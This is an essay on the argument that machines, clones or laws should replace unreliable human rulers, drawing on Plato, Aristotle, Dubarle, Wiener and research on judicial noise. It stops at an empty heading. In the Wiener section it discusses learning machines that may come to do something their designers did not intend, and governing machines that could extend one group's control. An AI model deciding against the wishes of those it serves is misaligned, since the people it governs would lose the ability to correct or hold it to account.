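# Replacing Human Rulers with Machines or Clones: The Argument from Human Unreliability

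## What the argument says and where it came from

According to the substitution argument, human beings should hand over some or all of the work of governing because their judgement is unreliable and something else would judge better. The proposed substitute is now usually a computer system. Novelists and futurists have also imagined cloned rulers, who would have the same nuclear DNA as some admired person, and digital replicas, which are software built to answer or decide as a particular person would. The argument belongs to the old dispute in political philosophy over who should rule and why, and most of its reasoning is far older than computers. Greek philosophers of the fourth century BC wanted to replace the ruler with something free of human appetites, and the best candidate they could find was law. A French friar described the machine version in a newspaper in 1948.

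### Four steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human officials judge unreliably.
2. A substitute would judge better.
3. Whoever judges better should decide.
4. The substitute does not bring the human failing back.

The conclusion is that the substitute should decide instead of the officials.

The unreliability of officials doesn't by itself show that a substitute should replace them, though people often argue as if it did. Surgeons make mistakes too, but that doesn't mean hospital porters should operate. If officials judge badly, many things could improve their decisions, including training, second opinions, appeals, clearer rules, and elections that remove bad ministers. Someone who favours a substitute has to show that it makes the same decisions better than officials who have these aids, not just better than a lone official on a bad day.

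We can test whether a substitute would judge better than a human ruler, at least where people agree on a standard. A forecast of next year's tax receipts, for example, can be checked a year later. But people disagree about what a good division of money between hospitals and prisons would be, so even if a substitute forecasts better, the claim that it would divide the money better may mean very little.

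The claim that the better judge should decide is a moral principle, so no test can establish it, and outside politics we often reject it. A woman's accountant may know better than she does how to spend her salary, but that does not give him a right to spend it. The principle needs to give the better judge legitimacy, meaning the moral right to make and enforce decisions that bind others. Whether good judgement alone can give anyone that right is an open question.

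Even if the substitute judges better, the human failing may come back, so the argument needs a separate claim that it does not. A machine might outperform officials in a trial and do worse in office, because people choose its goals, supply its data, pay for its upkeep and can switch it off. A clone of a wise judge is still a human being with a human temper. To check this last step, one has to look at the whole arrangement, including everyone around the substitute.

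### Five failings

"Unreliable" covers at least five different failings. Take an official who decides how much weekly support disabled people receive. She may be inconsistent, giving two people with the same condition different sums because one came on Monday and the other on Friday. Psychologists call this unwanted variation between judgements of the same case "noise". She may be biased, so that her errors lean the same way across many judgements, for example if she regularly underrates mental illness. She may act from passion, refusing a claimant in anger because he is rude. She may act from self-interest, if her bonus depends on how many claims she turns down. Or she may be ignorant, seeing a claimant in a good week without knowing that his illness comes and goes.

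These partly overlap. A lasting dislike of some group, for example, is a passion that produces a bias. But they have different causes and remedies, and treating one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

Suppose the right award is £100 a week and five people in identical circumstances apply. Different officials award them £80, £90, £100, £110 and £120. A formula then replaces the officials and awards each person £85. This removes the inconsistency but increases the total error from £60 to £75. Someone who thinks unequal treatment is wrong in itself might still prefer the formula, but that is a judgement about fairness rather than accuracy.

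The same thing happens with the other failings. A generous salary may stop an official from taking bribes but leave her as ignorant as before. Better information makes a corrupt official better at corruption. A machine doesn't get angry, but if its designers train it on the past decisions of angry officials, its outputs may reflect that anger. And although nobody can bribe a formula, someone might bribe the contractor who maintains it.

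Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, lists the usual complaints behind the idea of running algorithms for elected office. Human politicians suffer from fatigue, ignorance, self-deception and dishonesty, and various people corrupt them. Automated politicians do not tire, are hard to bribe and always have large libraries of information to hand. This is a fair case on self-interest and ignorance, but it does not address bias. Lechterman himself observes that the world's digital records contain plenty of bias, because the people who produced and preserved knowledge tended to favour certain groups. He allows that a sufficiently intelligent machine might read the critics of these biases and correct for them. That is possible, but the fact that a machine does not tire gives us no reason to expect it.

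### How much to hand over

Proposals also differ in how much authority they would transfer. Under the mildest, the substitute only advises: it recommends an award, and the official decides. Under delegation with human override, the substitute's decision takes effect unless a person steps in. Under full replacement, no official has the power to reverse the result.

Lechterman describes proposals along most of this range. In the "data democracy" imagined by the author Jamie Susskind, a central system gathers data from people's daily lives and tells politicians what citizens want, but the politicians still legislate. Lechterman's own thought experiment is the "algocrat", a machine that would rule by its own judgements about justice and the common good, with no duty to follow popular preferences. Evidence that supports one system may not support the other. A forecast can be worth reading but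 unfit to act on without human review, which is partly why modern defences of machine advice tend to go no further than a duty to consult it.

Each degree of machine control involves an awkward trade-off. If the machine only advises, the official's failings can still affect the decision, because she can ignore the advice whenever it suits her. Advice may be enough if the problem was ignorance, but it does little about corruption, since a corrupt official already knows what she ought to do. Full replacement takes her out of the decision, but it also removes the person who might have caught the machine's mistakes. Letting her override the machine is sometimes a sensible middle course. But an official who clears two hundred cases a day by pressing "accept" is not really checking the machine's decisions. One with the time and confidence to override them may do so most where she feels most strongly,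 which lets passion and self-interest affect the outcome again.

### Plato's spirits

Plato's *Laws* (trans. R. G. Bury, 1926) contains an early and quite complete version of the argument. Three old men are discussing a constitution for a new colony, and one of them, an Athenian, tells a story to explain what should rule it. In the story, cities were peaceful and just in the age of Cronus, the god who reigned before Zeus. Cronus knew that any human given unaccountable control of all human affairs would be filled with pride and injustice, so he appointed daemons, spirits of a nobler race than ours, as kings. The Athenian says we do the same with our animals, ruling them ourselves instead of putting oxen in charge of oxen or goats in charge of goats.

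The passage contains all four steps of the argument: human rulers go wrong, the spirits do better, the nobler race should therefore govern, and the spirits do not go wrong in turn. But Plato's complaint here is only about how power corrupts the person who holds it, not about rulers knowing too little or contradicting themselves. Cronus would therefore have gained nothing by appointing spirits who were cleverer than us but just as corruptible.

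Plato's diagnosis also leaves open a remedy that is not tried in the story. If pride and injustice come from *unaccountable* control, making the rulers accountable might prevent these faults or lessen them.

The comparison with herding is weaker still. Farmers are superior to sheep, but they keep them for wool and meat, so their superiority doesn't ensure that the sheep benefit. Plato can stipulate in his story that Cronus acts out of love for humanity and that his spirits take good care of us, but anyone proposing an actual substitute for human rulers has to show that it would also act for our good.

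Since the colony has no spirits to rule it, the Athenian proposes law in their place. He advises the colonists to imitate the age of Cronus by obeying reason, the immortal element in us, and to call reason's ordering law. Bury's note explains a double pun in the Greek, where *nous* (reason) resembles *nomos* (law), and the word for the dispensations of reason resembles the word for daemons. The Athenian goes on to say that the colony should give its highest office to whoever best obeys the laws, that magistrates are the laws' servants, and that ruin awaits any state where magistrates are masters of the laws.

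Human beings write laws, though, and Plato sees the difficulty at once. The Athenian reports a view that every government, whether a democracy or a tyranny, makes laws to keep itself in power and then calls those laws justice. He replies that laws made in the interest of a faction are not true laws, and that a city under them has no real constitution. That may be right by definition, but it doesn't stop a faction from writing the laws. Cronus kept out the human failing by choosing rulers of a different species, but it can return through whoever writes the rules for a substitute, whether that substitute is law or a machine.

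### Law as the substitute

In chapters 15 and 16 of Book III of the *Politics*, Aristotle considers whether a city does better under the best man or the best laws. *Aneu Orexeōs Nous* (Sadler 2012) quotes his main premise, that what wholly lacks the emotional part is superior, and that law lacks it while every human soul necessarily has it. The famous version of the argument is in chapter 16. In Benjamin Jowett's 1885 translation, whoever wants law to rule wants God and reason to rule, and whoever wants a man to rule adds a beast, because "desire is a wild beast" and passion perverts even the best rulers. Law is therefore reason unaffected by desire. Sadler notes that the popular rendering, "reason without passion", is a mistranslation, though not far from Aristotle's thought.

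Because the line includes even the best rulers, it blocks the obvious reply, which is to look for better people. If passion distorts even excellent rulers, choosing them more carefully can reduce the problem but never remove it. Aristotle is setting out the case that opponents of absolute kingship make, so the line is less a statement of his own view than many people who quote it suppose.

Freedom from emotion is also not obviously a merit in itself, since stones lack emotion too. A good law is good because of the reasoning in it, and the people who did that reasoning had desires like everyone else's. General laws still have an advantage, because a legislator who writes one does not yet know whose case will fall under it. She therefore has less opportunity to favour a friend or punish an enemy than a ruler who decides each case as it arrives.

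That benefit comes from the generality of law, which also causes a problem that Aristotle himself raises in chapter 15. Laws give only general rules and cannot cover each new circumstance, and a person may well deliberate better about the particular case.

Plato had made this complaint more forcefully in another dialogue, the *Statesman*, which Harold North Fowler translated in 1925. The main speaker, a visiting stranger, says that no simple rule can fit everyone for all time, because human beings and their actions differ too much and change too constantly. Law is meant to be such a rule, and he says it is "like a stubborn and ignorant man" who lets nobody act against his orders or even ask a question, although something better has turned up. He gives the example of a trainer who prescribes the same exercise for a large class because he cannot fit the regime to each body. He also describes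 a physician who leaves written instructions before going abroad. If the physician comes home early and finds that conditions have changed, it would be ridiculous for him to insist on what he wrote. The stranger praises a ship's captain who keeps his crew safe without written rules, by making his science his law.

The stranger concludes that the wise ruler should stand above the laws. He goes further than most modern defenders of substitution would. If a physician forces the right treatment on an unwilling patient, he argues, the patient has no ground to call it bad medicine. Likewise, subjects have no ground to complain of injustice when a ruler forces them to do what is more just. On this view, the better judge should decide whether or not the subjects consent. Both speakers agree that such rulers are very rare. The stranger's partner, a young man also named Socrates, says that a city of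 a thousand men could not produce even fifty first-rate draughts players, let alone fifty kings, and the stranger concludes that one must look for right rule in one or two people, or very few. Later in the dialogue he treats strict obedience to law as the second-best course for cities that have no such ruler.

Plato's *Statesman* argues that a lawmaker has to legislate roughly, for the majority, because nobody could sit beside each person all his life and tell him exactly what to do. For Plato, this was a fact about how many wise people there are and how many hours they have. Somebody who proposes a machine ruler can deny it, because a program can attend to a million people at once. If the program's judgement is good, this reason for rough general rules disappears. But people also lose the protection those rules gave them, since a substitute that settles every case individually can treat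 any individual as its controllers please.

The *Politics* has an answer to the comparison with medicine which I think bears on this, though Aristotle was thinking only of people.

Expertise is a reason to drop the rules only when we can trust the expert's motives. Doctors have nothing to gain by departing from good treatment out of friendship, because they collect their fee for curing the patient, whereas officeholders do many things out of spite or favour. A patient who suspected that his enemies had bribed the doctor would rather be treated by the book.

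Law still needs people, however. In the rendering given in *Politics (Excerpts)*, the defenders of law concede that it leaves some matters open. They reply that the law itself provides for officials to settle these matters by their judgement of what is most just, and to amend the rules when experience suggests an improvement. Officials' passions can still affect how they use this discretion, which is their freedom to choose within what the rules leave open. Law reduces the influence of a ruler's passions, and some recent writers see automation as a fuller rule of law because it might reduce that influence further.

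### The governing machine of 1948

Nobody in antiquity had a substitute for human rulers that could be both impersonal and attentive to circumstances, but the electronic calculators of the 1940s suggested one. On 28 December 1948 the newspaper *Le Monde* printed a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, under a headline announcing the coming of the *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. Futuribles, in its profile *DUBARLE Dominique*, describes him as a religious scholar and philosopher trained in mathematical logic. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the first articles on the new machines in the general press and points out that hardly any true computers existed when Dubarle wrote it.

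English readers mostly know the review from the long extract that Norbert Wiener printed in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). Wiener was an American mathematician, and Dubarle was reviewing his *Cybernetics*, a study of control and communication in animals and machines. In the English version, the governing machine may one day make up for the obvious inadequacy of the brain in dealing with the customary machinery of politics. In the French, which the activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), Dubarle writes of the inadequacy of the heads *and* of the customary machinery, so he blames institutions as well as brains. That weakens the case for a substitute, because one can repair institutions without replacing anybody. His verb, *suppléer*, can mean either to supplement or to stand in for, so the sentence does not settle whether the machine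 would advise rulers or replace them.

Dubarle builds the fantasy by careful reasoning from machines that already existed or seemed feasible, such as devices that sort information, run a postal-cheque office, play chess, or predict where an aircraft will be when a shell arrives. All of them collect data and work methodically towards a piece of knowledge or a decision. Since economic life and public opinion show some statistical regularity, he asks why a machine could not gather figures on production and markets, combine them with the average psychology of human beings, and work out what will probably happen next. If that is possible, he asks why another machine could not cover every political decision of a state, or of a single world government.

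He admits that human affairs yield only probabilities. But the anti-aircraft predictor also works with probabilities, and the chess machine shows that, within limits, a mechanism can find the most favourable move. Government then becomes a game in the sense of the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied how players should choose when the result depends on others' choices. This game is unusually hard because it has many players, complicated data and incomplete rules. A governing machine would make the state the best-informed player in every area and the sole coordinator of all the partial decisions. The state could then make any other player choose between immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, without violence from outside the game.

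This machine would remedy ignorance, since there is too much information for a person to absorb and too many consequences to trace, whereas Plato's spirits were a remedy for pride. Dubarle knew that a state that wins every game against its citizens has no more reason to be just than before, and considerably less reason to be careful. Triclot reads the article as a dystopia, and the text supports his reading. He adds that French engineers and planners later kept much of Dubarle's picture of the computer, as an instrument for the rational management of organisations, but did not keep the horror that accompanied it.

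Dubarle's main technical objection is that prediction is unstable. The rules of the human game change as people play it, partly because the players react to each result. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. He could find only two conditions that would make prediction stable. Either the mass of players stays ignorant and skilled players exploit this, perhaps also trying to paralyse the public's awareness, or the public has enough good will to leave the decisions to one or a few privileged players.

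On Dubarle's account, the machine judges well only once the people it governs have become docile, so the accuracy that is supposed to justify giving it power would partly result from its having that power. He probably overstated this, since some forecasts hold up even when everybody has read them, and a machine could keep revising its forecasts as people react. But anyone who defends the machine by citing its record in office would still have to show that the record isn't due to the population having become predictable. Dubarle ended by recommending that the cyberneticians bring in some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

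### Wiener's answer

Wiener agreed about the anthropologists and philosophers. He thought the real danger was that a person or bloc would use governing machines to increase their control over everyone else, since the machines were far too crude to seize power themselves. Political leaders might also govern without the machines, using techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He thought something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, where machine-like groups of men used game theory to make policy.

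This is an objection to one of the four steps, the claim that the human failing does not come back. Even if the machine has no ambition, the people who own it, instruct it and read its results still do, and the machine has made them more powerful.

A defender can reply that factions have always captured human ministries too. That is true, so Wiener has not shown that machine government is worse than the ordinary kind. A defender can also propose safeguards such as public ownership, open inspection and courts with power over the operators. These might work, but people with the same five failings would have to run them, so the government would still depend on human judgement, though in a different place.

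His reassurance about the machine itself is the weaker part of the answer. He was describing the machines of his day, whose great weakness was that they could not yet account for the range of possibilities in human life. Elsewhere in the chapter he is much less comfortable about machines that learn. He distinguishes a preference, a tendency that leaves other behaviour possible, from a constraint, which permanently fixes some feature of the behaviour. If the designers of a learning chess machine do not build in the rules of chess as constraints, it may turn without warning into a machine that does something else.

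From this he draws two warnings and illustrates each with a fairy tale. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes for a sum of money and gets it as compensation for his son's death. A decision machine that cannot learn is like the paw because it follows its instructions literally, so we should examine the principles on which it acts before we let it decide anything about our conduct. A machine that does learn is more like the djinn in the bottle, and need not decide as we would have or in a way we could accept. Wiener thought that anyone who hands such a machine a decision, hoping to hand over the responsibility as well, will still be responsible for the result.

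Wiener worried about a shortage of "know-what". He thought the United States had plenty of know-how, the ability to achieve a purpose, but too little sense of which purposes to have. He mentions an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano because the mechanism fascinated him, not out of any particular interest in the music. This weakens the claim that a substitute would judge better, at least in the form Dubarle's game suggests. A machine may find the best route to a goal, but somebody has to have picked the goal, and a person who picks badly may do more harm with excellent help than by bungling the job.

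Wiener was also critical of ordinary administration. He counted bureaus, armies, corporations and large laboratories as machines, even though their parts are flesh and blood, whenever they use people as cogs and levers rather than as responsible human beings. An office full of clerks who apply a rule that none of them may question already has most of what he feared in the governing machine, even if a human is nominally in charge.

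## How unreliable human officials are

Neither Plato nor Wiener could say how often officials judge badly, or by how much. Psychologists, criminologists and economists have since tried to measure this, mostly in courts, which decide thousands of similar cases and keep records of them. Their studies provide good evidence that officials are inconsistent, which supports the first step of the substitution argument. They provide much less evidence about bias and self-interest, and hardly any about the policy choices people usually have in mind when they wish for a better ruler.

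### Bias and noise

An error is the difference between a judgement and the right answer. When officials make many judgements, their bias is their average error, and their noise is how widely the errors scatter around that average, which statisticians measure by the standard deviation. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, popularised this sense of "noise" in their book *Noise* (2021).

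To combine the two, statisticians square each error and take the average:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

This works because each error is the bias, b, plus a leftover, d, and the leftovers average to zero. The squared error is then (b + d)² = b² + 2bd + d². When we average this over all the judgements, b² stays the same, 2bd averages to zero because d does, and the average of d² is the noise squared.

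The five officials in the earlier example award £80, £90, £100, £110 and £120 to people who should each get £100. Their errors cancel out, so their bias is zero. Their noise squared is 200, which makes their noise about £14. With no bias, their mean squared error is also 200. The formula that pays everyone £85 has no noise but a bias of £15, so its mean squared error is 225, slightly worse than the officials'. If it paid everyone £90, its mean squared error would be 100, half the officials'. A perfectly consistent rule does better than unbiased but noisy people whenever its bias is smaller than their noise. This is a serious argument for replacing officials, even with something as simple as a fixed formula.

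Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer. If one judge gives a man three years and another would have given him ten, they can't both be right, whatever the correct sentence is. Comparing judges can't reveal bias, since all of them might be too harsh.

Squaring the errors makes one award that is wrong by £20 count as much as four that are wrong by £10, and it treats overpayment and underpayment alike. Someone who thinks a year too many in prison is worse than a year too few would need a different measure.

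### The same case before different judges

In the 1970s, American federal judges had wide discretion in sentencing. Yang (2025) describes disparities so large that a defendant who got three years from one judge would have got twenty from another. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, called this almost unchecked power "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that professes to believe in the rule of law. But his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and real cases are hard to compare because no two are alike.

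Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, avoided this problem by giving every judge the same cases. In the autumn of 1979, interviewers visited 264 federal judges and showed each one sixteen short descriptions of a bank robbery or a fraud. Each description gave seven facts, such as the offender's age and criminal record, whether he led or followed, and whether the sum was under $1,000 or over $100,000. The researchers balanced these facts across the sixteen cases to separate their effects. The judges could choose any combination of prison, supervision and fine, but had to give the sentence the offender should actually serve. The researchers attributed to the judges any variation that the facts of the cases could not explain.

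Kahneman and his co-authors report that among 208 judges, two picked at random gave sentences for the same case that differed by more than three and a half years on average. The average sentence was seven years.

Clancy and colleagues cautioned that a real judge has far more than seven facts to go on, and that some of the disagreement might disappear with a fuller file. But they thought their figures probably understated the total inconsistency, because they did not measure how much a judge's own sentences for the same case vary over time.

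Researchers who ask judges about imaginary cases may also mistake inattention for disagreement, because a busy judge with nothing at stake may give the description only a few minutes. Andrzej Uhl, a doctoral student at the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, calls such answers "cheap talk" in an account by the institute.

In *Noise in judicial decision-making* (2026), Uhl and Justin Pickett used a better test, a Polish examination for people starting a judicial career. They examined the sentences chosen by 232 candidates. Each candidate had six and a half hours to read the same court file of more than a hundred pages and write a reasoned judgement, and each knew that career prospects depended on it. For the same offender, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. In a theft case, some would have dropped the proceedings or imposed a fine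 worth about six Big Macs, while others would have sent the thief to prison for four months. We can't attribute this spread to carelessness, though the candidates were beginners and might learn from years on the bench what sentences their colleagues usually give.

Records from working courts also suggest that judges are inconsistent. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compares judges within each of 159 American courthouses. In half of the courthouses, the judges' typical prison sentences differed by 16 months or more, and in five the gap was over 60 months. Seven had no gap. Three of those seven, El Paso, Del Rio and Las Cruces, are close to the Mexican border, where judges hear many similar immigration cases, so the similarity of the cases may explain the agreement there as much as the judges' own consistency does.

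The gaps in asylum decisions are even wider. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared immigration judges in the same Miami building who heard claims from Colombians. One judge granted asylum to 5% of these applicants and another to 88%. Differences in nationality can't explain the gap, because all the applicants came from the same country. Some judges may have had stronger cases or better lawyers before them, but it is hard to believe that this could explain a gap this large.

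Asylum applicants have a real grievance when their safety depends on which judge is free. A single machine that decided every claim would remove this grievance, as would sending every Colombian applicant to the judge who grants 5% of Colombian claims, but neither would ensure that the decisions were right.

### Parole before and after lunch

Judges who disagree with each other may have settled differences of outlook. It is harder to excuse a judge whose decisions depend on the time of day, which is why one study of Israeli parole hearings became so famous.

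*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over fifty days. The judges had 22.5 years of experience on average and sat on two boards that handle about 40% of the country's parole requests. They spent about six minutes on each case and took two breaks a day, for a mid-morning snack and lunch. At the start of each session they granted about 65% of requests. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break.

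This pattern is evidence about the judges only if the cases at the end of a session resemble those at the beginning. Danziger and colleagues had several reasons to think they did. The judge decided when to take a break, but did not see the coming files in advance. The order of cases depended mostly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings. The pattern also remained when they controlled statistically for the gravity of the crime, months already served, previous imprisonment and the availability of a rehabilitation programme.

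Danziger and colleagues speculated that making repeated decisions wears judges down, so they fall back on the easy answer of refusing the prisoner's request. Refusal does seem to have been less work, since favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and came with longer written verdicts.

In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), Jeffrey Rachlinski of Cornell, who studies judges' decisions, called the finding too neat to be plausible. He suspected that the judges had ordered their cases in some way the researchers hadn't noticed.

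Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, looked at data from another twelve hearing days and interviewed lawyers, a panel judge and other participants. They concluded that the order of cases was not random. The board tries to finish all the cases from one prison before it stops, and prisoners without a lawyer usually go last. Those prisoners are also less likely to get parole, so the parole rate would fall towards the end of a session even if the judge never tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remains when they control for legal representation, but Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not say whether it remains as steep.

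Glöckner's own criticism is that a perfectly rational judge could produce the same pattern of rulings as a hungry one. He simulated a judge who makes no mistakes and hears 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserve a favourable ruling. She works in one-hour sessions and postpones a case until after the break if she can tell that it won't fit into the time left. Favourable rulings take longer, so she tends to postpone those cases. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. The last rulings before the break are therefore nearly all refusals, and the postponed cases come first afterwards.

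The simulation doesn't fully explain the original results. Its sessions begin with about 45% favourable rulings, compared with 65% in the original study, and it gives the judge foresight, though the real judges supposedly knew nothing about the next case. When Glöckner removed this foresight, the decline disappeared. A decline of roughly 15 percentage points returned when he dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study had, and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before. He estimated that time management could account for 15 to 45 points of the original fall of about 60.

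*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), a discussion paper by four researchers, two of them from the original team, analyses new cases from the same setting. In 804 rulings, the share of prisoners who got parole fell from 60% to around 30% as the session went on. This time the researchers kept the last cases of each session. They also analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, and found little sign that judges were aiming at a fixed session length. The effect therefore looks real but about half as large as first reported, and the evidence still comes from one country's parole system and largely from one group of researchers. Meier and colleagues also mention a study of asylum judges in which the order effect runs the other way, with earlier applicants doing worse.

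They also used the order of cases to estimate the effects of parole. Prisoners released because their cases happened to come early in a session were less likely to return to prison than comparable prisoners whose cases came later and who were refused parole. If that is right, many of the late refusals were probably mistakes as well as inconsistencies, because they kept people in prison longer and made reoffending more likely.

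### Ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues based their explanation on a theory called ego depletion. According to this theory, acts such as resisting a temptation or making a hard choice all draw on one limited store of mental energy, so effort on one task leaves less for the next.

The theory has done badly in large tests. Glöckner cites a replication in which 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people and found an effect of d = 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero. (d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small.) A later test led by Kathleen Vohs, with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people, found an effect of 0.06. Glöckner calculates that the original fall in parole rates corresponds to a d of 1.96. If depletion is as weak as the laboratories found, it can't explain a fall of that size, or even the smaller one in the newer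 data.

However, the replications used short laboratory tasks, and a day of parole hearings is much more tiring. They therefore don't show that exhausted officials decide as well as fresh ones. Meier and colleagues review other evidence that judges are harsher when they are short of sleep, on hot days, and after their college football team has lost. Some of those results may prove just as fragile, but they don't depend on the idea of a store of mental energy.

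The replications weaken one common argument for machines. Some defenders of machine advice in government put ego depletion at the top of a list of human flaws, cite the Israeli judges, and then point out that computers don't get tired or suffer from low blood sugar. Both pieces of evidence are now weaker than they seemed, so the fact that computers don't get tired is a weaker reason to put them in office. The other flaws on such lists, like giving too much weight to first impressions or small samples, need their own evidence. If breaks do matter, the obvious first response is to give judges more of them, as Meier and colleagues suggest.

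### When experience helps

Officials who make policy also have to predict what will happen. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked for probabilities he could check later, typically of something staying about the same, increasing or decreasing. He then compared their forecasts with those of simple rules, including one that gave every outcome the same chance.

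The experts often did no better than random guessing, and Tetlock could not find a field in which they clearly beat crude extrapolation from past trends. Those with more expertise were more confident but no more accurate. Experts who drew on many different ideas and changed their minds when the evidence changed forecast better than those who fitted everything into one big theory. Governments could therefore improve their forecasts somewhat by listening more to the first kind of expert.

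Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied the skilled intuition of firefighters, had long disagreed about how far to trust experienced people. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed on two conditions for trusting their judgment. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the person must have practiced long enough to learn its regularities. Firefighters and nurses can meet both conditions, but nobody forecasting political events many years ahead meets the first.

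A finance minister mostly fails the second condition as well. The effects of a budget take years to appear and get mixed up with those of everything else, and by then the minister is often in another job. But politics also includes more regular work. A party whip, who estimates the votes before each division in parliament, finds out the same evening whether she was right, and after ten years of this her hunches are probably useful.

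Long service in a repetitive job is not enough to make an official reliable either. The Israeli judges had decades of experience, but a judge who refuses parole never finds out how that prisoner would have behaved outside. He can repeat the same mistake for his whole career without being corrected.

### What the measurements miss

Nearly all of this evidence concerns decisions that officials make repeatedly, about people in similar situations. Wars and constitutional reforms happen once, under conditions that never quite recur, so researchers can't compare how many governments would decide the same case. People also still argue decades later about whether the decision was right. Cabinets may well be as erratic about wars as judges are about sentencing bank robbers, or worse, but that is an inference by analogy. Tetlock's study comes closest to filling the gap, but he tested forecasts rather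 than choices.

Variation can also come from disagreement about values. In four of the sixteen cases, Clancy and colleagues asked each judge to identify the purpose of the sentence. The options were deterring others, deterring the offender, rehabilitating him, keeping him off the streets, and giving him what he deserved. A judge who wants to deter other fraudsters and a judge who wants to rehabilitate this one may choose different sentences without either making a mistake. This difference still counts as noise under the formula, which is based on a single right answer.

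A defendant shouldn't have to serve extra years because of his judge's philosophy of punishment, and a legislature can settle what punishment is for. Elected politicians are in a different position. Voters choose between parties partly to get different decisions, so if two governments divide the same money differently between hospitals and prisons, that may just mean that the elections worked. A machine that always divided the money the same way would be more consistent, but it would favor one side of a political disagreement.

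Finally, none of these researchers measured corruption, one of the main complaints about human rulers. A lot of noise also doesn't imply a lot of bias. Danziger and colleagues found no significant difference in how the judges, all of them Jewish, treated Jewish and Arab prisoners. Someone who wants to replace officials because they take bribes or favour their own group needs other evidence.

### Reducing noise without replacing anyone

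One way to make officials more consistent without replacing them is to give them guidelines. Anderson, Kling and Stith measured what happened when American federal judges had to start following sentencing guidelines in the late 1980s. The expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 17%, or 4.9 months, to 11%, or 3.9 months. The gap fell less in months than in percentage terms because sentences became longer. The figures imply that the average rose from about 29 months to 35. These are the sentences that judges announced, which parole could shorten before the guidelines. Even so, they illustrate how a rule can make judges more consistent while moving all of them in one direction, and measuring their consistency doesn't show whether that direction was right.

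In 2005, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines. According to Criminal Legal News' *If You're Unlucky or Black, Your Prison Sentence Could Be 63 Percent Longer*, researchers who compared more than 140,000 cases from 30 cities found that the differences between judges' sentences then grew in 25 of them. This is fairly good evidence that the guidelines had made sentencing more consistent.

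Guidelines have the fault Plato's stranger found in all law: a simple rule can't fit everyone. Legislatures therefore let judges choose from a range of sentences to allow for unusual circumstances. As Uhl and Pickett observe, the same range lets judges treat identical defendants differently, so allowing discretion means accepting some noise.

Averaging avoids this trade-off. If several officials judge a case independently and the office uses the average of their answers, the squared noise is divided by the number of officials. With two of the officials from the disability example, the mean squared error drops from 200 to 100, which is as good as the formula that pays everyone £90. With four, it drops to 50. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, because if all four officials underrate mental illness, their average will too. The officials also have to write down their answers before they discuss the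 case, or the most confident one may persuade the others and leave the office with only one opinion. The Israeli parole boards included a criminologist and a social worker, but the judge alone made the decision, so the board didn't average out the judge's noise.

An even simpler remedy is to tell judges how they compare with their colleagues. Uhl points out that a judge can be the harshest in the district without knowing it, because each judge assumes the others do much the same. A yearly table of average sentences would cost almost nothing. Averaging the decisions of four officials costs about four times as much as using one, so an office that decides a million claims a year will probably do it only for the hard ones.

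## Whether machines decide more reliably

Asking four officials to judge every claim is expensive, whereas a program costs little more to run on a million claims than on a thousand. The saving is only worth having if the program judges at least as well as the officials, which is the claim made in the second step of the substitution argument. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the middle of the last century, and the formulas have mostly done as well or better at predicting outcomes that could be checked later. Lawyers have recently begun to compare judges with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their results are harder to interpret because a court case often has no agreed right answer.

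### Clinicians and equations

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book about two ways to make predictions from the same information. A parole board that knows a prisoner's age, record and test scores can ask an expert to judge whether the prisoner is likely to reoffend, which Meehl called the clinical method. Or a clerk can put the same facts into an equation whose weights come from the histories of earlier prisoners. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods, and in all but one the equation did at least as well as the experts.

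In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the results of 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about human health and behaviour with those of equations. The equations were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the equations were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Equal accuracy is enough for someone who wants cheaper administration, but it does little to support the claim that machines should rule because they judge better.

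Much of the equations' advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg, another American psychologist, built equations that imitated individual clinicians by estimating how much weight each seemed to give to each fact. The equations usually diagnosed patients better than the clinicians they imitated. Each equation kept its clinician's biases but applied them the same way every time, removing only the random variation in the clinician's judgments.

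Experts often object that statistics describe groups, while they have to decide about one particular person. Meehl answered that someone forced to play Russian roulette just once would still want the revolver with one bullet rather than the one with five. He did accept that an expert should sometimes overrule the equation. If it predicts from years of habit that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, a colleague who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But experts tend to find such exceptions too often, and overruling the equation usually makes their predictions worse.

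### Bail in New York

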